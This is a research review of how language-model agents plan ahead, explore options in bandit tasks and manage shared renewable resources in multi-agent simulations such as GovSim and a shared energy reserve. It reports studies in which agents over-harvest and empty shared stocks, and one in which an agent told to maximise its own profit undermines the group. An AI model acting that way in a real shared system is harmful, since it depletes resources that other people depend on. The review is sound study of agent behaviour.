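Taking the highest-scoring action is optimal if the score includes the value of the next state, as in the Bellman equation. A model can move towards such a score by writing out consequences before it chooses. If the shop's agent writes that the goods will spoil tomorrow unless someone repairs the cold store, it will probably score the repair above the painting. The proof excludes this because it fixes the scores before choosing the payoffs, whereas a real model reads about its situation before it scores anything.

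One result in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* counts against the assumption. In ALFWorld, a simulated home where agents do chores by text command, a standard agent that alternates reasoning and acting completed 61.3% of tasks, and 77.8% with FLARE added. But a model that reasoned before acting and had been trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) reached 77.4% without a separate search program. That is less than one task below FLARE in the 200 that the researchers sampled.

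Stronger models provide more evidence of this kind. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks, such as moving parcels by truck or restacking up to 477 blocks, and tested models on them without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best specialised planning program tested solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. It recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, so memory may have helped with those, but it did nearly as well as before on the other four.

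But a long plan does not always require deep lookahead. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) measures lookahead as the number of rounds of search needed to identify the correct next step. By this measure, a corridor of 100 rooms needs a lookahead of only 1, because there is never a choice to make. Some of the planning tasks have a similar shortcut. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path and must arrive with enough single-use spanners to tighten some nuts. Walking past a spanner can leave the worker with too few, but picking up every spanner prevents this without any search. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which also works for any number of blocks.

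Performance also varies between models and puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of tasks in an easier planning test without help, while GPT-5.4 needed a planning program around it to do as well. *CubeBench* (2025) used a Rubik's cube, which offers few shortcuts to a model that does not know a standard method. GPT-5 did well on cubes one to four moves from the solution, but every model tested failed at eight. Each further move multiplies the possible positions roughly tenfold, so the models more likely failed at eight moves because they could not search enough positions than because they preferred the nearest gain.

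All these puzzles set a goal and accept any valid plan, without tempting rewards along the way such as a full lake or a healthy cash balance.

### Lookahead that does not affect the choice

The best evidence for the greedy account comes from models that write out future moves. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* used four-in-a-row, a two-player game, on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers turned 9,696 reasoning texts from 14 models into trees of the moves each text considered. The longest line of play in a tree averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model, compared with estimates of four to six for human players.

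They then asked which way of using the tree best predicted the model's move. One rule evaluated the positions at the ends of the branches and carried those values back to the present, as a chess program would. Another evaluated only the position right after the model's move. This shallow rule predicted better for every model they fitted. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the shallow one in 1,236 turns and the deep one in 512. A third rule could give the deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to 0 for every model.

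For three of the models, the researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and let the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they restored only the paragraphs on that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered this by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the deeper analysis seems to have had almost no effect. However, a paragraph about the first move may state a conclusion that the model reached through the deeper analysis, and restoring that paragraph would restore the conclusion too.

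The study covers one game, and it leaves out the leading commercial models because their developers show only summaries of the reasoning. It therefore shows that a model can write out a search and then ignore it, but not that the strongest current models do so when managing a budget.

A model that acts without first writing out its reasoning probably looks ahead even less. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still reasoning. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. The probes did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when they became more than 90% accurate. On easier questions, they could roughly predict the answer early on. The counting answer can't be known before counting, so this isn't evidence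 of carelessness, but it does suggest that the model works out the answer through its written steps, and that an agent which has to answer at once can't do the same work internally.

Agents can fail even when a perfect simulator shows them what follows from an action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment, where the models could try an action before taking it. The tasks included sliding boxes in a warehouse and crossing a frozen lake. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues made simulation compulsory, average success fell on every kind of task. Agents got stuck in loops, misread the results or kept making new plans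 without acting on them. The claim that one more step of lookahead is enough assumes that an agent simulates correctly and then acts on the result, and these agents often failed to act on it.

Ignoring deep lookahead can also be sensible if the lookahead is unreliable. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent used a language model to simulate its plans for the board game Diplomacy before playing them in the real game engine. The plans looked more successful in the simulation than they were in the engine. As the agent compared more candidate actions, the predicted gain kept growing but the real gain did not. The four-in-a-row researchers suggest a similar explanation for their own results. They also suggest that models may have learned to look for obvious threats instead of comparing outcomes, or that the models' architecture may be bad at carrying values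 back from distant positions. The researchers did not test any of these three explanations.

### What training might have to do with it

Two features of training could produce shallow lookahead. Models first learn by imitating text, and text usually records what people did without the alternatives they considered. Developers then often reward models for single answers or short tasks, so later results don't affect the reward. Researchers have tested both explanations, but mostly in small models or in tasks unlike resource management.

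Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied imitation in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, reducing planning to finding a route through a network. They trained a very small model on examples of valid routes, ten for each pair of start and destination. They prove that such a model learns only how often each step followed the current point on the way to a given destination. It does not learn where steps lead, so if the examples contain routes from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, the model does not combine them into a route from A to C.

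Reinforcement learning did better in the same network. The model produced its own routes and received a reward for valid ones. Wang and colleagues show that, with the simplest reward, this is mathematically the same as imitating the model's own successful routes. The improvement came from exploration, because the model found valid routes that the original examples lacked. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for small models that had to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. When the string was long and few training examples showed the full working, imitation alone failed, and reinforcement learning afterwards helped.

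If the second explanation is right, rewarding later results should make agents more far-sighted. *CollabLLM* (2025) introduced such a reward for conversation, which rates a reply by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) varied how many future turns such a reward covers and found that two worked best. A shorter horizon missed delayed effects on the user, while a longer one added noise because the outcome also depended on many later replies. Extending the horizon therefore helps only while the trainer can still tell which action caused the result.

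The test closest to managing resources comes from Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to buy stock for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. In early attempts, they rewarded it for restocking single items well. Its daily scores rose, but its result over the 90 days got worse. This shows that a short-term reward can hurt long-term results, but it does not prove that the reward shortened the model's lookahead, because a model that looks far ahead would also do badly if it were pursuing the wrong measure.

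A model trained on a short-term reward can still write long plans. The model in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) learned noughts and crosses from a reward for single moves, yet it wrote plans such as "if I play here, the opponent must block there". In two examples it chose the best possible move while describing the board wrongly, at one point counting one empty square when there were at least five. The plans in those examples were based on the wrong board, so they can't explain why the moves were good.

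The opposite approach is to reward only complete success. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess puzzles and gave a reward only if every move in the solution was right. On easy puzzles, this training mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also strengthened correct moves that the models had almost never made, but it reinforced some wrong moves too. In most of the larger models, the chance of finding a solution at least once in 16 attempts hardly improved. Much of the gain came from choosing more reliably among moves the models could already find.

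## Settling too early: not paying to find out

Lookahead helps an agent only if it knows what its actions lead to. Otherwise it has to explore, as the shop in the first section did when it placed a trial order with a new supplier. The alternative, exploitation, is to use whatever looks best so far.

Such a trial is an investment that pays off only through better choices later, so an agent that ignores later periods will never pay for one. (The information can also concern the agent's own affairs, as with the agents in a later section that skip costly bookkeeping in a simulated firm.)

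### When a trial is worth its cost

The standard test is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round, an agent picks one of several options without knowing their average payoffs, and sees only what that option paid. Nothing runs out and the options stay the same, so only what the agent has learned carries over between rounds. The problem therefore isolates the value of information, but it leaves out the cash and stock that a real manager would use up on trials.

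Regret measures what an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, write it as

regret = sum over options of δᵢ · E[Nᵢ]

where δᵢ (not the discount factor here) is how much less option i pays on average than the best one, and Nᵢ is how often the agent chose it. Six rounds on an option that pays 10 less than the best add 60 to the regret.

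Suppose a shop makes a profit of 50 per order from its usual supplier. A new supplier would bring 80 per order with probability 0.2 and 30 otherwise, and one order shows which. That trial order brings 40 on average, 10 less than the usual supplier. Afterwards the shop uses the better supplier and makes 56 per order on average, 6 more than before. The trial lowers expected total profit over two orders, from 100 to 96, but raises it slightly over three, from 150 to 152, and substantially over 20, from 1,000 to 1,104.

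Impatience could also justify refusing the trial. With endless rounds and a discount factor of d per round, the trial is worthwhile if 6d/(1 − d) is above 10, which means d must be above 0.625. The models in *EconEvals* were far more patient than that about money, so impatience is unlikely to be the reason if one of them refuses such a trial with many rounds left.

### How bad luck becomes permanent

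One trial of each option rarely shows which is better. Suppose a greedy agent tries two options once each, then always picks the one with the higher average. If the options succeed 60% and 50% of the time, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better one fails its first trial and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then zero, and the worse option's average can never fall to zero after its one success, so the agent never tries the better option again.

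A standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB) prevents this by adding a bonus to each option's average:

score = average payoff + C · √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is how many times the agent has tried the option, and C sets how much the agent explores. An option's bonus keeps growing while it goes untried, so UCB eventually tries it again.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models explore without special training. In their main test, one option succeeded 60% of the time and each of the other four 40%. A run had a suffix failure at round t if the agent never chose the best option from t to the end. GPT-4 with a basic prompt had such failures in over 60% of its 20 runs of 500 rounds. With some other prompts, the model had the opposite fault and kept choosing all the options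 about equally often. The only combination of model and prompt that avoided both faults was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each option's results and an instruction to reason step by step.

The problem did not show in the rewards from shorter runs. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, even though in half of its ten runs it never chose the best option after round 50. In some runs it found the best option by luck and stayed with it, which made up for the other runs. At 500 rounds, its reward was clearly lower than UCB's.

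### Greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why models settle early. They gave three sizes of Gemma2, an open model with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, 50 rounds on each of 64 bandits. With ten options and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the options on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 options, even the largest models tried 45%. The models tried most of these options in the first ten rounds, then kept to the best one they had seen.

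The smallest model also had a frequency bias, repeating whichever choice was most common in its record even if that choice had produced low rewards. To measure this, the researchers wrote histories of random choices and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The 2B model picked the most frequent option 96% of the time, compared with only 14% for the 27B model. If an agent with this bias worked from a log of past orders, each order from the usual supplier would make the next one more likely.

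The third fault is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right rule and then does something else. Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right option 87% of the time. When its calculation was correct, it still made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the right one only 21% (the paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy share). The study defines the greedy choice as the one with the highest score among options already tried, so in these cases the model had calculated that it should try a new option but didn't.

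Reinforcement learning helped somewhat. The researchers let the models write their own reasoning and rewarded them with the payoffs of their choices. This lowered regret and raised the share of options that the 2B model tried by about 12 percentage points. A bonus for each new option raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. The largest improvement came without training, from having the software try every option once at the start. The 27B model then nearly matched UCB, so it could use the information well once it was available.

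### Better averages, more abandoned options

Training can raise average reward and still leave an agent more likely to give up on the best option. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits of 50 rounds and tested them on 300. They trained some by imitating worked UCB calculations and others by reinforcement learning, including one version that earned a reward whenever its choice matched UCB's. The table shows results for the 7B model with five options:

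| Policy | Average reward, 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Never chose the best option from round 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Imitation of UCB calculations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| Reward for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Pure greedy rule | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25.0% |

The untrained model's rate was 0% because it never settled on any option and so never abandoned the best one, and its reward was poor. Each policy had only 64 runs, so the difference between the trained models and UCB is small in absolute terms. The 9.4% is six runs and UCB's 4.7% is three.

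The reasoning of the model trained to match UCB is better evidence. In 98% of cases it used the UCB formula with ln(n + 1) in place of ln t. With C at 0.5, the true bonus for an option tried once is about 1.0 at round 50 and 1.2 at round 300. In the model's version the bonus stays at about 0.4 until the option is tried again, so an option that starts badly may never get another chance. Chen and colleagues explain that UCB itself is mostly greedy late in a run, so a model can earn most of the reward for matching it by being greedy.

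An average can hide this fault. Suppose the wrong option loses 0.5 a round. A cautious agent spends 30 rounds on trials and loses 15 in every run. A hasty agent settles at once and is right in 91 runs out of 100, but in the other nine it loses 150 over 300 rounds. Its average loss is 13.5, so it looks better. Over 1,000 rounds, its average loss rises to 45, while the cautious agent still loses 15. An owner with only one firm also faces a 9% chance of the large loss, whatever the average is.

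Training on tasks other than bandits can also reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Qwen3-4B was left to explore freely and discovered 28.5% of the important places, objects and states before reinforcement learning on tasks, but 18.8% afterward. The opposite result for Gemma2 may come from the difference in training tasks. Bandit training rewards a model for finding a better option, whereas training on tasks that a model can finish without exploring doesn't reward exploration.

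### When settling early is right

Greedy play is not always a mistake. Zhou and colleagues split regret into a one-off cost of learning and a cost that grows with the horizon T:

T · sum over worse options of δᵢ · P(settling on i for good)

Exploring more loses more reward to trials of worse options, but it makes settling permanently on one of them less likely. If T is small, an occasional permanent mistake can lose less reward than the trials that would prevent it. This is why the pure greedy rule in the table above earned almost as much as UCB over 300 rounds, even though it abandoned the best option in a quarter of its runs.

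However, Zhou and colleagues recommend rules that are not purely greedy. These rules score each option as (successes + α)/(trials + β) and pick the highest score. With α = β = 0, this is the greedy rule, and an option that fails its first trial scores zero. With α = β = 2, the same option scores 0.67. If a rival succeeds half the time, its score soon drops below 0.67, and the first option is tried again. With well-chosen values of α and β, such rules matched or beat the standard methods in simulations.

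Settling early also loses little when the options differ widely, because a few trials are usually enough to tell them apart. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 two options that produced a reward 75% and 25% of the time. The models rarely rechecked the worse option, yet at their best settings they earned about 73 to 74 rewards in 100 rounds, close to the average of 75 from always choosing the better one. With two equally good options, the models stuck mostly to one in at least 90% of runs at the least random setting, but this did not reduce their expected rewards.

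Having many options can also favour greedy play. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains that if many options are nearly as good as the best, a greedy agent quickly finds one of them while UCB is still trying every option. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that if each try either succeeds or fails and there are more than √T options, greedy play on a random subset is about as good as possible in the long run.

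For 50 rounds, √T is about 7, so 10 and 20 options both exceed it and count as many. Gemma2's failure to try them all is therefore weak evidence of short-sightedness by itself. With 20 options, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short run. With 10, their regret was higher than UCB's, and trying every option once worked well, which shows that more exploration would have helped. To call an agent short-sighted, a tester has to show that the trials it skipped would have increased its total reward within the horizon.

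### Whether newer models still settle too early

Some newer models explore simple bandits well. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three options with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Its regret scale runs from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the options had meaningless names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had regret of about 0.15, the same as the UCB algorithm. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the setting, and OLMo-3.1-32B's reached 1.00. OLMo could have found the best option by trying each one once. These names misled Gemini less, but misleading product descriptions raised its regret to 0.56. A model may therefore skip trying an option because the option's name or description already suggests how good it is.

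Larger models can also settle on one option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two older models send each of 50 questions to one of two helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. In most of the 30 runs, each model settled on one helper within a few rounds, often the worse one. But the stakes were low, since always choosing the worse helper would give only five fewer correct answers on average than always choosing the better one. The better helper was also hard to identify. Even after 25 trials of each, the measured difference would have a typical error of 14 percentage points, more than the true gap of 10.

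*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this objection because its tests score only the best result found, so a poor trial uses up a query but does not lower the score. In one test, a model searches a tree in which some branches start well and then level off, while others start badly and end much higher. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 0.58 of the maximum, against 0.94 for a simple rule-based program of a few lines. With 60 queries, it reached 0.77 against 0.97. Across the three kinds of test, GPT-5 achieved between 62% and 93% of the program's score. The much smaller Qwen3-4B beat GPT-5 on the tree test, so making a model larger does not reliably fix the problem.

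Reasoning seems to help more with using evidence than with gathering it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked models to find which of four buttons was most likely to show red. The models could test the buttons before answering, but only the final answer counted. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from testing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Every model was worse than people at gathering evidence.

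Two studies of more recent models suggest why this is hard to fix. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments on seven laboratory datasets. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts but kept proposing experiments close to those already in their record. Telling them to explore changed nothing. When the researchers removed the record and let a model learn from past results only through a statistical tool, it explored much more, though its final results were not measurably better.

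Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to act on their intention but fail to identify which experiments would be informative. This differs from the knowing-doing gap in Gemma2, where the model identified the right option and then chose another. The models' preference for options similar to past ones resembles frequency bias, except that frequency bias favors the most repeated option.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found that models can repeat tests too often or too rarely. Five models had 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant, and could use each one to test a new variant or repeat an earlier test. They had no tools and no memory beyond the record in each prompt. On one set of real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tested only 2.4 different variants on average and ended with one worth 0.84, while a simple rule reached 6.09. A list of untried variants helped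 it and Gemini 2.5 Flash close most of the gap, so they had repeated tests largely because they couldn't come up with new variants worth trying. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on an artificial data set, where it repeated only 14% of its tests and often chose a winner based on one lucky reading.

GPT-6.1 Sol struck a better balance. On the real protein data, it reached 6.36, slightly above the simple rule, though that lead is uncertain. On the artificial data, all five models did worse than the rule.

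## Using up resources that would have grown back

In tests where an agent harvests a renewable resource, the prompt usually states how fast the resource grows and the maximum amount there can be, so the agent doesn't need to explore. To preserve the resource, it only has to take less than it could. But in most of these tests several agents share one resource, and even a patient, farsighted agent may use it up because it expects the others to do so first.

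### GovSim

GovSim, the simulation used for the lake example in the first section, runs five agents on the same model. Piatti and colleagues use the same arithmetic in three scenarios. Fishers share a lake, shepherds share a pasture where each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month, and factory owners share a river where each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water.

Each month starts with a harvest phase, in which the five agents privately decide how much to take. The software carries out all their decisions at the same time, and everyone then sees them. In the discussion phase that follows, the agents can talk about anything, and then the resource regrows. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock.

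Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, and the survival rate is the share of runs in which it lasts all 12. Total gain is what an agent collects over the run. Over-use is the share of harvest decisions that exceed the sustainable amount. Survival alone can mislead, since agents that never harvested anything would get a perfect score.

The study dates from 2024, and its models are now of historical interest. Each had 15 runs, five per story:

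| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

When Piatti and colleagues prevented agents from discussing their use of the resource, over-use rose by about 22% for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. Most of the discussion had been negotiation, and the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

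Piatti and colleagues blame the collapses mainly on the agents' failure to work out long-term effects. When they asked each model in isolation how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and models that did better on this question also kept the resource alive longer. They then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It lengthened the resource's survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total by 29 units.

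That result is evidence against impatience, because an impatient agent would already have known that the stock would shrink and disregarded it. It is less useful for distinguishing shallow lookahead from poor coordination, because the sentence contains a forecast but also gives all five agents the same number to aim at, so they no longer have to guess what the others will do.

### Why five patient harvesters can still empty the lake

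A lone harvester who leaves one fish in the water has two next month. If five harvesters split next month's fish equally, one who leaves a fish gives up a whole fish and gets back at most two fifths of one. The return can be lower because fish left beyond the first 50 tons add nothing. With n harvesters the return is at most 2/n, so with three or more, a harvester who leaves a fish gets back less than one.

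Suppose all five are fully patient, care only about their own catch and know which month is the last. In month 12 each takes as much as it can, which is 20 tons if the lake is full. In month 11 each compares one ton now with two fifths of a ton in month 12, and takes the ton now. The same comparison applies in every earlier month, so they empty the lake in month 1 and get 20 tons each. If each had taken 10 tons a month through month 11 and they had then split the whole lake in month 12, each would have got 130 tons.

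Agents running on Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B or Claude 3 Haiku collected exactly 20 units. An agent that sees only the current month would get the same score as one that sees all 12 and trusts nobody. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether these models were short-sighted or had reasoned backward from month 12, though the second seems unlikely.

Repeated play changes the calculation if nobody knows when it will end. Suppose each agent takes 10 a month as long as all the others do. An agent that breaks the arrangement can take the 60 tons that the other four leave, after which there is no lake. Keeping to it is worth 10/(1 − δ), so restraint pays when

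10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, or δ ≥ 5/6

The minimum monthly discount factor rises from 1/2 for a lone harvester to 5/6 for five, but even the least patient model in *EconEvals* showed a much higher one with money, about 0.98. An agent with that much patience still needs confidence that the other four will hold back. If it expects them to empty the lake this month, it gains nothing from restraint at any discount factor.

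Talking can create that confidence if the agents agree on a number, though it doesn't change the payoffs as sanctions do. An agent that takes one ton too many gains one ton and loses two fifths of a ton, so a fine of more than three fifths of a ton makes the extra ton a net loss. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on people who share fisheries and pastures, and notes that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found communities that sustained such resources for a long time through monitoring and graduated sanctions.

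GovSim has no fines, so its agreements break easily. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth that they had told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch nearly halved. In one run that survived, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to harvest less.

### Newer agents that cannot talk

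In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim on Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, with extended reasoning switched off. They removed the discussion and the universalization sentence. With a standard prompt to reason before acting, the lake lasted 5.6 months on average, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4, although the arithmetic is the same in all three.

Many agents asked for half the pool in the first month, which would have been the right amount for a single harvester. They had looked a month ahead and calculated correctly, except that they left out the other four agents. They still asked for half when the researchers raised the number of agents from five to as many as 100. The researchers told other agents to predict what their companions would do and respond to that. Most versions of this prompt made the agents expect heavy harvesting, so they tried to harvest first.

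Yuan and colleagues propose prompting each agent to work out how the group should divide the task, and then to take the part that matches its own label, A0 to A4. The added steps deal only with who takes what and don't encourage the agent to be more patient. With this prompt, the resource lasted 10.2 months on average, and the group's total catch rose from 155 to 400 units. For this model, much of the loss therefore came from failing to divide the resource.

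The researchers also extended the game to 120 rounds. In the lake scenario, agents with the new prompt harvested sustainably almost to the end, then used up the stock in the final rounds. This is correct play at the end of such a game, so a drop in the survival curve there is not a sign of failure. In the similar 20-round game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents (2026)*, the group's total is likewise highest when everyone preserves the stock until the last round and then takes all of it.

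The agents did worse with the pasture and the river. Half of the pasture runs had ended by round 12 and half of the river runs by round 28. The agents usually divided the sustainable half of the pool by five, but then, in a single round, they divided the whole pool by five and took nearly all of it. If the chance of this mistake is the same in every round, it is about 6% a round for the pasture and 2.5% for the river. A mistake that rare may easily not occur in a 12-round run, but an agent managing a real fishery would eventually make it.

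Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found another sign that coordination matters. They kept the GovSim lake and its discussions but told the agents how they related to each other, for example whether they trusted one another. They compared all-friendly with all-hostile groups of three agents, across four models and three kinds of relation, and the friendly groups clearly managed the lake better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The fish growth rate and the reward for catching fish were the same for both groups, so neither impatience nor a short horizon explains the difference. However, friendly relations did not reliably beat a prompt that left relations out, so hostility may have hurt more than friendliness helped.

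### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared agents' use of a resource with what rational agents would do, which is a more precise test than whether the resource survives. Four agents running on the same model each manage a household that produces some electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Each household's own supply falls 2.75 kWh short, so the group needs 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. An agent can draw on the reserve, contribute to it or switch off part of its household's demand. The public grid supplies anything still missing as "fallback" energy. The agents are instructed to maintain their own service for as long as the run lasts. They can't communicate, and they aren't told that the run has 24 rounds.

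The reserve regrows like a fish stock. If S is its level, K its capacity (60 kWh at the start) and r its growth rate, it gains

r · S · (1 − S/K)

each day. Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full, and stops when it is empty. The researchers varied only r, which put the nightly need at 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of the fastest possible regrowth. They measured a reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of its half-full level. A gap of 0 means it never fell below that level, and a gap of 1 means it was always empty.

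They also computed two benchmarks with the same equations. A social planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise the group's service. Under open access, each household maximises its own service and ignores the harm its use does to the others. Both benchmarks depend on a discount factor δ (γ in the paper), which the agents never see.

| Need as a share of peak regrowth | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% |
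|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Open access, δ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Open access, δ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social planner, δ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents left the reserve healthy unless the need exceeded what regrowth could cover, in which case they drained it. At 120%, 29 of the 30 runs depleted the reserve almost completely, on average between rounds 14 and 20, and more than 93% of the fallback energy came in the second half of the run. The depletion was avoidable, since the planner maintained the reserve. Self-interest doesn't fully explain it, because selfish households with a discount factor of 0.95 also conserved. The agents' gaps match those of selfish households with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92.

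At 120%, the group needed 11 kWh a night and the reserve could regrow by at most 9.2 kWh. To avoid drawing down the reserve, each household had to give up only a little under half a kilowatt-hour, less than 5% of its demand, ignoring wear on the storage. Instead, the agents' requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth across the three models, almost exactly the group's full need. They seem to have mostly covered each night's shortfall as it came, much as GPT-5.2's financial advice let spending follow each year's income.

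Two things weaken the case for calling this short-sighted. First, the agents didn't know how long the run would last. If δ is the chance that the run continues for another round, the expected length is 10 rounds when δ is 0.90 and 20 when it is 0.95. An agent that guessed 10 or 12 rounds would have had good reason to use up the reserve. Second, saving the reserve was not clearly better even over the 24 rounds played. It would have meant switching off about 44 kWh of demand in total, which the benchmarks count as 22 kWh of fallback because they give demand switched off half the weight of fallback. The agents' fallback averaged between 17 and 40 kWh, plus whatever demand they switched off. Most of the damage from emptying the reserve would come after round 24, because an empty reserve no longer regrows.

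Second, the open-access benchmark describes one stable outcome among selfish households, found by an approximate search over simple policies. Households conserve the resource in that outcome, each expecting the others to do so, but draining it might also be stable if they all expected that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth and failed coordination could each produce the same pattern, and that their experiment can't separate them.

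Increasing reasoning effort affected the models differently. At high effort, Gemini's gap at 120% fell from 0.46 to 0.10, which suggests that the model had not been working out the consequences before. The gaps of GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3 did not measurably change.

### Groups that write their own laws

If sanctions help people, agents should do better when they can make laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in the GovSim lake write laws as short computer programs. A law could set catch limits, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Software tested each proposal and showed the agents a preview of its effects, and they could pass it by majority vote for all later rounds. Each agent needed seven units a round, from its catch or savings, to stay alive.

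Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, running each one five times per condition. When fish were plentiful, laws raised the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds with no starvation from 52.5% to 75%, though this gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a harder version, the lake's capacity shrank, and the group could survive only by saving fish from the early rounds. With or without laws, 5% of runs succeeded. The failures may not all reflect short-sightedness, because average supply exactly equalled what five agents needed, which left even a far-sighted group no room for error.

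In the harshest version, the lake could not feed five agents unless they had stores from elsewhere. No run succeeded without laws, and one in 40 succeeded with them. The agents saw that the group had to shrink. Across the three versions, 17% of proposed laws would have expelled a named member, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed.

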